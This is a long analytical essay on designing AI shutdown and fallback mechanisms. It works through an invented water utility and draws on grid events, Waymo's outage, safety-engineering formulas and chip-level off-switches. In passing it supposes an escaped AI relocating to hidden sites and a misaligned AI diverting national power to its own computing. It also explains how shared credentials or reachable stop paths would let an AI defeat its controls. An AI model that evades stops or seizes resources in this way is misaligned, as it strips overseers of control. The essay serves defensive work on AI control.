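The Effective Altruism Forum essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* is more optimistic about controlling AI through electricity. It argues that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but cannot easily move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts and needs land, cooling and transformers. Controls on power may also fail for different reasons from controls on software or chips, so having both adds resilience. That is a good reason to keep the option of cutting power, even if it is used last. But the argument applies best to very large sites. Colgan and colleagues point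 out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an escaped AI could use smaller, less visible sites. They doubt that cutting the power will work if the AI can move to new machines faster than people can find it and order a cut.

The utility's AI is one of Vermeer's easy cases, because staff know where it is. The utility should put the emergency power switch between the backup batteries and the servers, because cutting power at the grid connection would only start the generators. The switch must not affect the pumping stations or their surge protection.

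### What happens when large data centres leave the grid

Cutting power to a large data centre can also endanger everyone else on the grid. Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If the data centre suddenly disconnects, plants keep generating the power it was using for a while, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise far enough, protective equipment disconnects power plants, lines or customers, which can disturb the balance further and spread the failure.

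This danger became apparent in Northern Virginia in July 2024. A transmission line failed, and data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment from the changing voltage. Gottlieb puts the lost demand at 1.5 gigawatts. According to a Reuters article republished by C3, a conservative climate group, the grid operator PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, had to cut power plant output to avoid possible cascading outages across the region.

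A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that 3.8 gigawatts of demand went offline, the most in PJM's history. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *Downed Power Line Reveals a Growing AI Data-Centre Problem*, reports that about 3.1 gigawatts went offline within roughly 30 seconds. A grid normally recovers from a line failure like this in a few seconds, but this one took more than ten minutes. Nobody lost power, although 404 Media reported that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago.

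In both years the data centres disconnected from the grid while their computers kept running. An emergency order to disconnect them could likewise destabilise the grid without stopping the AI.

Grid operators are now trying to prevent accidental disconnections. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) predicted mandatory "ride-through" rules, which require equipment to stay connected through a brief disturbance. In November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, sent federal energy regulators separate proposals for computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Ride-through rules would not make a deliberate cut safe, because the grid operator would still have to lower generation in step with demand, perhaps by disconnecting 1.5 gigawatts in 15 stages of 100 megawatts.

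The invented utility's servers use about 100 kilowatts, one fifteen-thousandth of the demand lost in July 2024, so switching them off would not disrupt the grid. A greater concern for the utility is that a voltage disturbance caused by distant data centres could trip many of its pumps at once, whatever the AI was doing.

### Removing power at once or stopping under control

Engineers who design machinery distinguish between ways of stopping it. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

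- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power available.

Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop a saw, but it may be dangerous in a chemical reactor. Some reactions release heat, which cooling pumps carry away. If someone cuts power to the whole plant, the cooling stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. The rising pressure can then burst the vessel or force out toxic gas. To shut the reactor down safely, operators first have to stop feeding the reaction and keep the cooling on until the mixture is cold.

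Perez describes the same concern in US workplace law. Even when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger, the law allows for stopping it "in a safe and orderly manner".

At the invented utility, a category 0 stop of every pump would be abrupt and could burst a main. In a category 1 stop, the pumps would slow over several minutes and then switch off. Category 2 is useful when staff expect to need the pumps again soon.

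The AI's authority should end at once, while the pumps slow gradually under local control as each station changes to its stored schedule. Waiting for the AI to finish its own orderly shutdown would give a captured AI time to do more damage, but stopping the pumps suddenly may itself cause an accident.

Power failures complicate this plan. Perez notes that in a common fail-safe design, losing power or a signal moves the plant towards its safe state, as when a spring closes a valve once the electricity holding it open fails. But a pump that loses power stops abruptly, which can send a pressure wave through the main. Engineers can fit two protections that work without electricity, software or anyone's permission. A heavy flywheel keeps the pump turning for a while, and a tank of compressed air connected to the main absorbs the pressure wave.

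### The 90-second surge

A pressure surge can burst one of the utility's mains within 90 seconds. Suppose a relief valve can prevent this by diverting water into a tank. If a person has to decide whether to open it, the response takes too long:

| Step | With a human decision | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the surge | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Decide to act | 45 seconds | None |
| Send the command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
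| Move the valve | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 100 seconds | 55 seconds |

If a person has to decide, the valve finishes opening 10 seconds after the main may have burst, whereas the automatic trip finishes opening it 35 seconds before the main could burst.

To meet the deadline, an operator would have to notice the alarm, understand it and decide within 35 seconds, even if every other step went to plan. Someone might manage this in a drill, but it would be unreliable at four in the morning. The utility also can't give operators 45 seconds to veto an automatic trip, because the wait would count against the same deadline.

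If a gauge and a small controller beside the valve reduced detection and command to 5 seconds in total, a response that waits for a human decision would take 80 seconds. That would meet the deadline, but an operator who hesitated for another 11 seconds would miss it. The automatic trip would take 35 seconds with the same equipment.

Making the valve move faster is less attractive, because a sudden change in flow creates a surge of its own. In a main 5 kilometres long, a pressure wave travelling at 1,000 metres per second takes 10 seconds to reach the far end and return. If the flow changes steadily over a longer period, the pressure change is roughly:

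2 × density of water × length of the main × change in speed ÷ time taken

Changing the flow speed by 1 metre per second over 30 seconds changes the pressure by 2 × 1,000 × 5,000 × 1 ÷ 30, or about 330,000 pascals, a little over three times atmospheric pressure. Moving the valve in 15 seconds would double the pressure change, so a designer who wanted the faster shutdown might have to install stronger pipes.

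The automatic trip will sometimes act on a faulty reading. The utility could reduce these false trips by installing three gauges and requiring two to agree. It can also tolerate a few, since each one sends water into a tank for several minutes and doesn't affect the rest of the city's supply.

Once the valve opens, it should stay open until a person resets it. Otherwise the AI could order it closed again in its next five-minute cycle. With this lock, nobody has to stop the AI within 90 seconds, so staff can find out why the pressure rose before deciding whether to withdraw the AI's permission.

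### Making sure the stop works

**The stop path should be independent of the AI.** Asking the AI's own program to stop is convenient for maintenance but may not work in an emergency. Perez argues that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so it has to rely on controls that the AI cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". The utility therefore needs gauges, logic, power and communications that are separate from the AI's. Engineers should trace the stop path and check whether any account the AI uses could change any part of it. They should check the alarm software in the same way, because operators who see only normal readings will have no reason to order a stop.

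Perez recommends checking who sent a stop command and whether that person may order that stop. The check has to operate independently of the AI, so that the AI cannot decide whether a valid order applies to it. A station could require a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce, and the utility would store the keys where the AI cannot reach them. Each command also needs a number that the station accepts only once, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine stop command and send it again later.

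The stations should check signatures themselves so that a stop command still works when the central login server is down. The pressure trip needs no signature because it responds to a gauge beside the valve and accepts no commands over the network.

**Cancelling pending instructions.** A halted AI leaves behind scheduled tasks and commands already on their way, and Perez says a clean stop has to cancel each of these in turn. When a station receives a stop, it should delete the AI's pending settings, reject any commands that arrive late and load a schedule that the AI has no permission to edit. Stopping a valve partway through a movement could be dangerous, so engineers need to decide beforehand whether it should finish or return. Staff also have to look for instructions outside the control system, such as orders for chemicals or messages to contractors.

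**Staff should confirm the stop by measurement.** A blank screen in the control room does not prove that the AI has stopped. Staff should check flow, pressure and the electric current each pump draws, using instruments that do not report through the AI, and check that the stations no longer accept its commands. If the AI sends settings every five minutes, a minute without commands proves little, and it would be safer to watch for at least two full cycles.

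This check matters more as the number of stations grows. If each of 40 stations responds to a stop command 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99^40, or about 67%. In roughly one citywide stop in three, at least one station would stay under the AI's control. Even at 99.9% per station, this would happen about once in 25 stops. The control room therefore needs a separate confirmation from every station and a crew ready to visit any station that doesn't confirm.

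### An order for the water utility

The slower cuts can begin while the faster ones are taking effect, so staff should not wait for each to fail before preparing the next. For the invented utility, a sensible order would be:

1. If pressure rises dangerously, the automatic trip opens the relief valve and locks it open.
2. Staff withdraw the AI's permission at every station. The stations delete its waiting commands and move gradually to their stored schedules.
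3. Staff confirm the change from independent instruments and send crews to any station that has not responded. If the utility rents its model, someone calls the supplier at the same time.
4. Engineers disconnect the AI's servers from the network but leave them running while they copy the logs and the contents of memory.
5. They turn off automatic restart, stop any spare copy, and then stop the program and the model.
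6. They cut power to the servers if these do not respond, or once the records are safe.

The fourth step needs judgement. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act is the only American proposal that would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data when the government orders a stop. Those records could show whether an intruder, a faulty sensor or the model itself caused the trouble, which would help staff judge when it is safe to restart. But if the AI is still reaching equipment through a connection staff cannot find, they should cut power to its servers immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

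## Keeping the service safe without the AI, and testing that it works

Once staff withdraw the AI's permission, the hypothetical utility's pumping stations follow their stored schedules. The city then depends on those schedules being suitable for that day's conditions, on protective valves that may not have moved for months, and on people who can run the pumps by hand. The utility can test all of these in advance, although some tests prove less than they seem to.

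### Choosing a safe state

Switching a machine off is safe only if nobody urgently needs what it provides. Patients on ventilators need a hospital's electricity, so the hospital's safe state is to run essential equipment on generators, with batteries covering the seconds before they start. The hospital can stay in that state until the fuel runs out. In the invented utility's safe state, the pumps slow down and the tanks supply the city for 12 hours at most.

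Most safe states last only a limited time, so a designer has to plan a sequence of them. Each state has to last longer than it takes to reach the next. At the utility, the relief valve protects the mains while the pumps slow down, and the tanks supply the city while crews travel to the stations. The crews can then run the pumps for weeks. The designer should record how long each state lasts and what power, staff and communications it needs.

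Perez describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, controls how a country allocates its electricity. The AI diverts power to its own computing, and the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water shut down. Stopping the AI does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over several days, and people have no other supply in the meantime.

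The AI in this scenario is imaginary, but a shortage like this is realistic. In early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria, microbes that live in seawater, shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

If the plants recover at a steady rate over three days, the shortfall adds up to 36 hours of normal use, and tanks that hold 12 hours' supply run dry after about 13 hours. If the authorities can halve consumption at once, the shortfall drops to 9 hours of normal use, and the tanks last until the plants can meet the reduced demand.

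Perez wants the law to require this kind of reduced service. During an AI interruption, utilities, hospitals and banks would have to maintain a defined minimum, such as enough water for essential needs, but would not have to restore normal service immediately. According to Perez, neither continuity law nor AI law currently requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the US government would only have to consider requiring a switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

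### The cars that stopped in San Francisco

The usual safe state for a driverless car is to stop. On 20 December 2025, stopping caused serious trouble in San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large robotaxi fleet. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that signals began failing around noon but did not cause the cars notable problems at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose sharply and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

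Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the cars resumed driving by themselves. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The small remainder still did harm. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

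The human backup was overloaded too. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for its fleet, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. If 20 operators each answer one request a minute, they can handle 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person.

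Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the software treats each car as independent. Even if stopping is safe for one car, it may be dangerous when several hundred cars do it.

The power outage weakened several safeguards at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals. It also cut power at Waymo's own facilities, so the company started recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

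Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going out and the surge in requests, which supports his view. Still, the surge would have mattered much less if the cars had not needed an answer from a person.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also tell the fleet about a regional outage, so that cars do not have to ask for help at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). A stopped car also needs enough charge to get out of the way later. On 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic again (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). Texas will require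 robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

The invented utility could repeat Waymo's mistake if each station were set to request instructions from the control room whenever it lost contact with the AI. Staff would get 40 requests at once, possibly with the telephones down. Each station therefore needs a default it can follow without waiting for a reply.

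### The layers beneath the AI

Perez lists the protective layers of a process plant: an operator who responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Each covers failures that the others may miss. The water utility could arrange its own layers like this:

| Layer | What it does | How fast it acts | What it needs of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local controller | Rejects unsafe targets and follows a stored schedule if the AI stops | Within seconds | A program and limits that the AI cannot edit |
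| Safety instrumented system | Opens the relief valve when pressure crosses a threshold | Within a minute | Gauges, logic, power and a valve |
| Mechanical protection | Flywheels and air tanks soften a surge | Immediately | No software or electricity |
| Manual operation | Crews set pumps and valves by hand | Within hours | Staff, keys, radios and paper maps |

The local controller's limits should cover how fast a setting changes as well as how high or low it goes. For example, a pump might be allowed to run at 40–90% of full speed and change by no more than 5 percentage points a minute. If the AI ordered it to drop from 80% to 40% at once, the controller would spread the change over eight minutes.

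A separate safety instrumented system is useful even though the local controller could open the relief valve itself. Engineers change the controller's program fairly often, to add a pump or adjust a schedule, and each change can introduce a fault. The safety system has one simple task, and its program may stay the same for years. It can also act when the controller is causing the danger.

Each layer should be separate from the AI in at least three ways:

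- **Software:** a faulty update could otherwise disable the AI's controls and the protection against them on the same night.
- **Network:** a broken cable or a flood of traffic could cut off both, and an intruder who reached one could reach the other. The Triton attackers showed that safety controllers are a target in their own right.
- **Credentials:** an AI or intruder holding an administrator's password could change the limits that are supposed to restrain it.

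If the local controllers and the safety system accept the same password, they can fail together much more often. Suppose the controllers miss one dangerous command in 10, and the safety system fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose they share a password, and an intruder has it in one dangerous incident out of 50. Both then fail in at least one incident out of 50, which is at least 20 times as often.

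The layers cannot be completely separate, because they protect the same pipes and one flood could reach them all. One technician might also miscalibrate every gauge. The utility should list whatever the layers still share and decide whether it can accept the risk. The AI may read the safety system's gauges through a data diode, which lets data out but not in, so the AI cannot use that connection to change how the system works.

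The connection between the AI and the stations also needs a default state. Gruetzemacher argues that an automatic cut-off for AI should disconnect the AI if the cut-off itself is compromised. The utility can accept that default only because its stations can keep operating without the AI.

### How often the protection will fail

A safety system spends most of its life waiting. A relief valve that seized in March looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or a surge arrives. Engineers call this an undetected dangerous failure, and they use its rate to estimate the average probability of failure on demand:

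average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval ÷ 2

The probability that the valve has failed is zero immediately after a successful test. It rises steadily until just before the next test, when it equals the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. The average probability over that time is half its final value.

Suppose the valve and its gauges have 0.02 such failures a year, or one every 50 years. With yearly tests, the average chance that the protection isn't working when a surge comes is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. With quarterly tests, it is 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0025. If a dangerous surge occurs once every two years, the utility can expect one surge without protection every 200 years with yearly tests, or every 800 years with quarterly tests.

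The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant, so the valve is neither wearing out nor suffering from early defects.
- The failure rate times the interval is small, well below one.
- Each test finds every dangerous failure.
- Staff repair a failure at once, or protect the main in another way until they do.
- Surges arrive at times unrelated to the tests and to the valve's condition.

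Real tests often break the third assumption. Staff might move the valve only partway, to avoid disturbing the supply, and so miss a fault that stops it opening fully. Suppose the quarterly test finds 80% of failures, and only an overhaul every ten years finds the rest. The average becomes:

(0.8 × 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.2 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022

That is almost nine times the 0.0025 the utility thought it had achieved. Monthly partial tests would barely improve it, but a full annual test would help a great deal.

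Tests can also cause failures. A technician may close off the relief valve to test it and forget to reopen the connection. If this happens in one test out of 500, and nobody notices until the next test, it adds 0.002 to the probability that the valve fails when needed, however often the utility tests. A second person should check afterwards that the connection is open.

A second relief valve also helps, but shared causes of failure limit the gain, as they do with a second controller. With quarterly tests, one valve's probability of failure is about 0.0025. If 15% of failures have a shared cause, the probability that both valves fail is about 0.15 × 0.0025, or 0.0004, which is roughly a sixth as high.

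The formula suits valves, gauges and relays, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from maintenance records, but not the AI, because software does not wear out. An AI may work perfectly on ordinary days and fail every time a particular combination of readings appears.

### What a clean test record can prove

A utility may want to show from its own tests that a stop mechanism fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

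n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The utility therefore needs 299 consecutive successes. If one test fails, it needs 473 tests in total to support the same claim. As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 ÷ n.

Testing one valve every quarter would take almost 75 years to reach 299 tests. Testing one valve at each of 40 stations every quarter could reach that number in just under two years, but the results can be combined only if the valves are similar and their failures are independent. If one server sends all 40 valves the same stop command on the same morning, the tests provide a lot of evidence about the valves but much less about the server.

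Running 299 tests on one valve in an afternoon would not tell the utility whether the valve will move after three months of standing still, either. A valve that has just moved will probably move again, so the utility has to leave it still for three months before each test.

AI makes a clean test record harder to interpret. Shelby notes that an AI may give different outputs for identical inputs, which makes tests hard to reproduce. An update to the model or its software can also make earlier results irrelevant. Simulation can test the stop logic thousands of times after each update, which is worth doing, but it won't reveal a seized valve or a crew without a key.

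Full drills are too rare to prove much statistically. Twelve successful drills, which take three years at one per quarter, support only the claim that the takeover fails less than 22% of the time. Drills are still worthwhile because they let staff find problems while there is time to fix them.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A utility with a thick manual for running without its AI may still be unable to do so, most simply because it lacks the staff. Suppose manual operation takes eight crews of two. Keeping 16 people on duty around the clock would take nearly 80 employees, each working 35 hours a week. Keeping them on call would cost much less, but the time they took to arrive would use up some of the 12 hours.

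Other fallbacks fail because nobody has used them. A hand valve may have rusted in place, or the paper map may omit a main that the utility laid last year. Stored schedules go out of date too, so engineers should compare them with actual demand every few months.

Loss of skill is harder to see. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

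More recently, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, which suggests that skill can fade quickly. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

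Pump operators do different work from pilots and doctors, so it is uncertain how fast a control room would lose its skills. If operators are like pilots, they will remember how to start a pump long after they have lost the habit of working out which one to start. Drills should therefore test judgement as well as the physical work. For example, staff could estimate tank levels from flow readings, or decide which district to supply first.

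Skilled people may also hesitate. Perez cites research showing that airline pilots whose approach to the runway is unstable abandon the landing and try again only about 3% of the time, although the rules require it. Perez also notes that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them, as operators do at a utility with a reliable AI. The utility should give the duty manager a specific point at which to begin a manual takeover, such as ten minutes without valid commands.

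### A takeover drill for the water utility

Shelby explains that UK financial firms have to show they can keep disruption within set limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. A water utility can use the same standard. A drill on a mild weekday morning, with full tanks and the best engineers on site, would not meet it because the conditions are not severe.

In the invented utility's drill, an exercise leader withdraws the AI's permission at all 40 stations at 3 a.m., without warning the shift. The leader then announces that a large main is closed, which makes the stored schedules unusable. Crews have to take over the 16 stations that can provide a minimum service.

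The tanks are 70% full, which leaves 8.4 hours of water. The utility reserves two hours of that for firefighting, so the crews have 6.4 hours. Staff take 30 minutes to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and 90 minutes to assemble the crews. Each station then takes one crew an hour, including travel.

| Crews that turn up | Time to take over 16 stations | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
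| 8 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours to spare |
| 4 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 24 minutes to spare |
| 3 | 6 hours | 8 hours | Tanks fall into the fire reserve |

After the takeover, the crews should run the stations for another 24 hours, which includes a change of shift and the morning and evening peaks in demand. The first drills should cover one region, with the AI ready to resume control. The leader should end any drill that endangers the real supply and record it as a failure.

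The utility fails the drill if any of these things happens:

- The tanks reach the fire reserve before crews control all 16 stations.
- Pressure falls below the safe minimum in any district, or a crew causes a surge that opens a relief valve.
- Staff use the AI's forecasts, screens or login to run the pumps.
- Success depends on someone who was not on duty or on call that night.
- The next shift cannot take over from written notes.
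- Managers postpone the drill because they are short of staff or think it is too risky.

The last criterion is strict because an AI can fail on a night when the utility is short of staff. Managers who think a planned takeover is too dangerous probably do not trust their own fallback. If the utility fails the drill, it should treat pump control as irreducible (Tier 1 in its register) and reduce the AI's authority until the utility passes a repeat drill.

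### Preparing for a shutdown beyond the utility

Governments might deliberately shut down infrastructure to contain an AI that had escaped human control. Gruetzemacher's most drastic class of measures includes cutting power and halting production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

As with the utility's own AI, leaders will be more willing to order such a shutdown if people can still eat and keep warm. Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations are politically easier to achieve than slowing AI development. They would also help in other disasters.

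Gruetzemacher lists food and power first, followed by medicines and, in cold countries, natural gas in winter. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on that research, and nobody outside government knows whether US plans would work on a national scale.

The argument about leaders' willingness applies only when a person has to give the order. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it does not cover automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which act at a set threshold. Preparation would still reduce the harm from an automatic shutdown.

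A greater danger is that leaders will trust untested preparations. A government that believed its hospitals had fuel for a week might order a shutdown, then learn on the second day that many had none. Untested plans could make a shutdown more likely without making it safer, so the case for preparation depends on national drills, which are much harder to arrange than a one-night drill at a water utility.

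The utility can at least prepare its own part. If residents cut their use from 260 litres a day to 130, the pumps must move 130,000 cubic metres a day. At an assumed 0.3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, that takes 39,000 kilowatt-hours. Diesel generators that burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour would need about 10,500 litres a day, so three days' fuel would roughly fill one large road tanker. Every few years the utility should repeat its takeover drill on generator power, with mobile phones switched off and no deliveries of fuel or treatment chemicals.

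## Building in a mechanism for self-termination

Most ways of stopping the hypothetical utility's AI depend on someone noticing trouble and acting on it, but people sometimes do neither. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez examined 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found no stop in about 80%. People mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system when the harm was economic or informational, and the technical means when it was physical.

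A self-terminating system does not need anyone to shut it down. But its designers have to choose the trigger and the severity of the response years before anyone knows what the emergency will look like.

### Halting, erasing and destroying

The mildest form of self-termination is a halt, in which the AI stops sending commands and shuts down. The model stays on disk, so staff can restart it within minutes, but an intruder who still has access can restart it too. Most of the evidence survives, although the contents of memory disappear when the machines lose power.

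Erasing the model is more drastic. Overwriting the weights can be slow (a 200-gigabyte file takes 100 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second), and it leaves any other copies intact. A quicker method is to keep the weights encrypted and destroy the key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a machine can wipe it almost instantly, and nobody could recover it by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The US standards agency NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including stolen copies.

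Destroying the key does not stop a model that is already running, because the processors work with decrypted weights in memory, so the mechanism also has to cut power to the machines. Neither step stops a thief who has already copied the decrypted weights or the key.

If the utility's offline backup uses the same encryption key as the running AI, a single false trip destroys both. If the backup has its own key, kept in a safe at another site, staff can restore the AI, but so can anyone else who opens the safe. A design cannot make the AI both impossible to restore after an attack and easy to restore after a mistake.

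Erasure also removes evidence. Without the weights, investigators can't test whether poisoned data taught the model a fault. The utility should therefore use a different key for the logs it copies to a separate machine. None of the forty legal instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what an operator has to preserve when a system stops.

The most drastic option is to destroy the hardware, for example by blowing tiny fuses inside the chips. This stops anyone from using those machines again, which could matter to a government whose chips an enemy is about to capture. For a water utility, destroying the hardware would have almost no advantage over erasure.

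| Strength | What it prevents | What nobody can recover | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Further commands from this copy | Contents of memory, once power is off | Someone restarts the AI or steals its weights |
| Erasing the model | Use of any copy encrypted with the destroyed key | The model, unless a copy has another key, and any tests on it | Someone runs a copy made after decryption |
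| Destroying hardware | Any use of those machines | The machines and records stored only on them | Someone runs a copy on other machines |

The difference between halting an AI, erasing it and destroying its machines matters most after a false trip. Suppose staff need 30 minutes to restart a halted AI, 6 hours to restore an erased one, and 8 weeks to replace destroyed machines. With one false trip every two years, the utility would lose an average of 15 minutes, 3 hours or 4 weeks of AI control a year. A trigger that is reliable enough for a halt may therefore be far too unreliable for erasure or destruction.

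### Precedents from rockets and payment terminals

Rockets carry the best-known self-destruct mechanism. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracked the rocket and could send a radio command that set off charges to split its propellant tanks. Some newer rockets use onboard computers instead. Since 2017, those on SpaceX's Falcon 9 have compared the rocket's position and speed with preset limits and destroy it if it goes outside them.

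Rocket flight termination systems have ended a flight that was going normally and have been slow to destroy a rocket that was out of control. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because they had lost its tracking data. Rocket Lab later found that a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly and that the rocket had been flying normally. In April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control, and its termination system fired the charges as designed. The rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk. Evidently, checking that the charges fire was not enough to show that the rocket would break up promptly.

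A utility can copy several features of flight termination, such as separate sensors, separate power and limits that engineers set in advance. Rockets also transmit their measurements throughout the flight, so investigators have the data even if the rocket is destroyed.

The comparison with a rocket's self-destruct system fails because shutting down a water utility's AI may not leave people safe. Officials clear ships and aircraft from the danger area before a launch, so it is acceptable for wreckage to fall into the sea, and nobody on the ground needs the rocket to keep flying. They cannot clear a city of everyone who depends on its water. The utility may also have a second copy of its AI, whereas there is only one rocket to destroy.

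Payment terminals and the hardware modules in which banks store their keys use tamper-triggered erasure. A typical design keeps the keys in memory that needs constant power and surrounds it with a mesh of fine wires. Drilling through the case breaks a wire and erases the keys. A flat backup battery can also erase them by accident. Banks accept this risk because a stolen key could cost them far more than a dead terminal, and they can load new keys into a replacement. The trade-off is reversed for the water utility, because thieves with its model would do less immediate harm than an outage that the city could not cover.

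*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan to bring this kind of protection to AI chips. A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything that passes in and out of the chip. If it detected an intrusion, it would wipe its secrets and could blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls this a "proposed technology". In a pumping station or a flooded basement, damp or a careless repair could easily register as an intrusion.

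### How a dead man's switch works

An ordinary kill switch needs a working connection to deliver the order to stop. A dead man's switch reverses this, so that the AI needs a working connection to keep its authority. At the invented utility, it could work like this:

1. Every minute, the controller at each pumping station sends a new random number to a small computer in the control room, which the AI cannot reach.
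2. That computer checks that nobody has pressed the stop button and that the independent tank gauges look normal. If so, it signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The station checks the signature and restarts a timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the station rejects the AI's settings and moves gradually to its stored schedule.

The number is new each time, so old replies can't be reused. A cut cable, a crashed computer, a loss of power in the control room or an attacker blocking the signal has the same effect as a deliberate stop. The switch works whatever the AI is trying to achieve, unlike designs that rely on giving an AI goals that favour shutdown.

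The harder problem is deciding what the signal should prove. Trains have long had a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in position, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls, and the train derailed at high speed, killing seven people. The inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in place. The pedal could detect weight but could not detect whether the driver was alert.

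A signal that a computer sends automatically could mislead the utility, because it shows only that the computer is running. Asking staff to press a button every minute would be no better, since they would have to press it 1,440 times a day and would soon do it without looking or write a script to do it. It would be more useful to automate the checks each minute and have someone enter a tank level from an independent gauge once a shift, with a warning well before the deadline.

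### Chips that need renewed permission

Governments that want to be able to stop AI chips owned by someone else face a different problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach shielded chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. The chips would have to stop by themselves when their permission to run expired.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an early version of this idea. Every advanced data-centre chip would carry a security module that blocked the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. Many commercial chips already had some of the necessary parts, but their makers had not designed them to resist a well-funded attacker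 with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix that.

A single module gives attackers one target. Petrie therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through each chip, every one of them a separate dead man's switch:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority that grants permission.
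3. The authority signs the number with a secret key, which creates a licence for that block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

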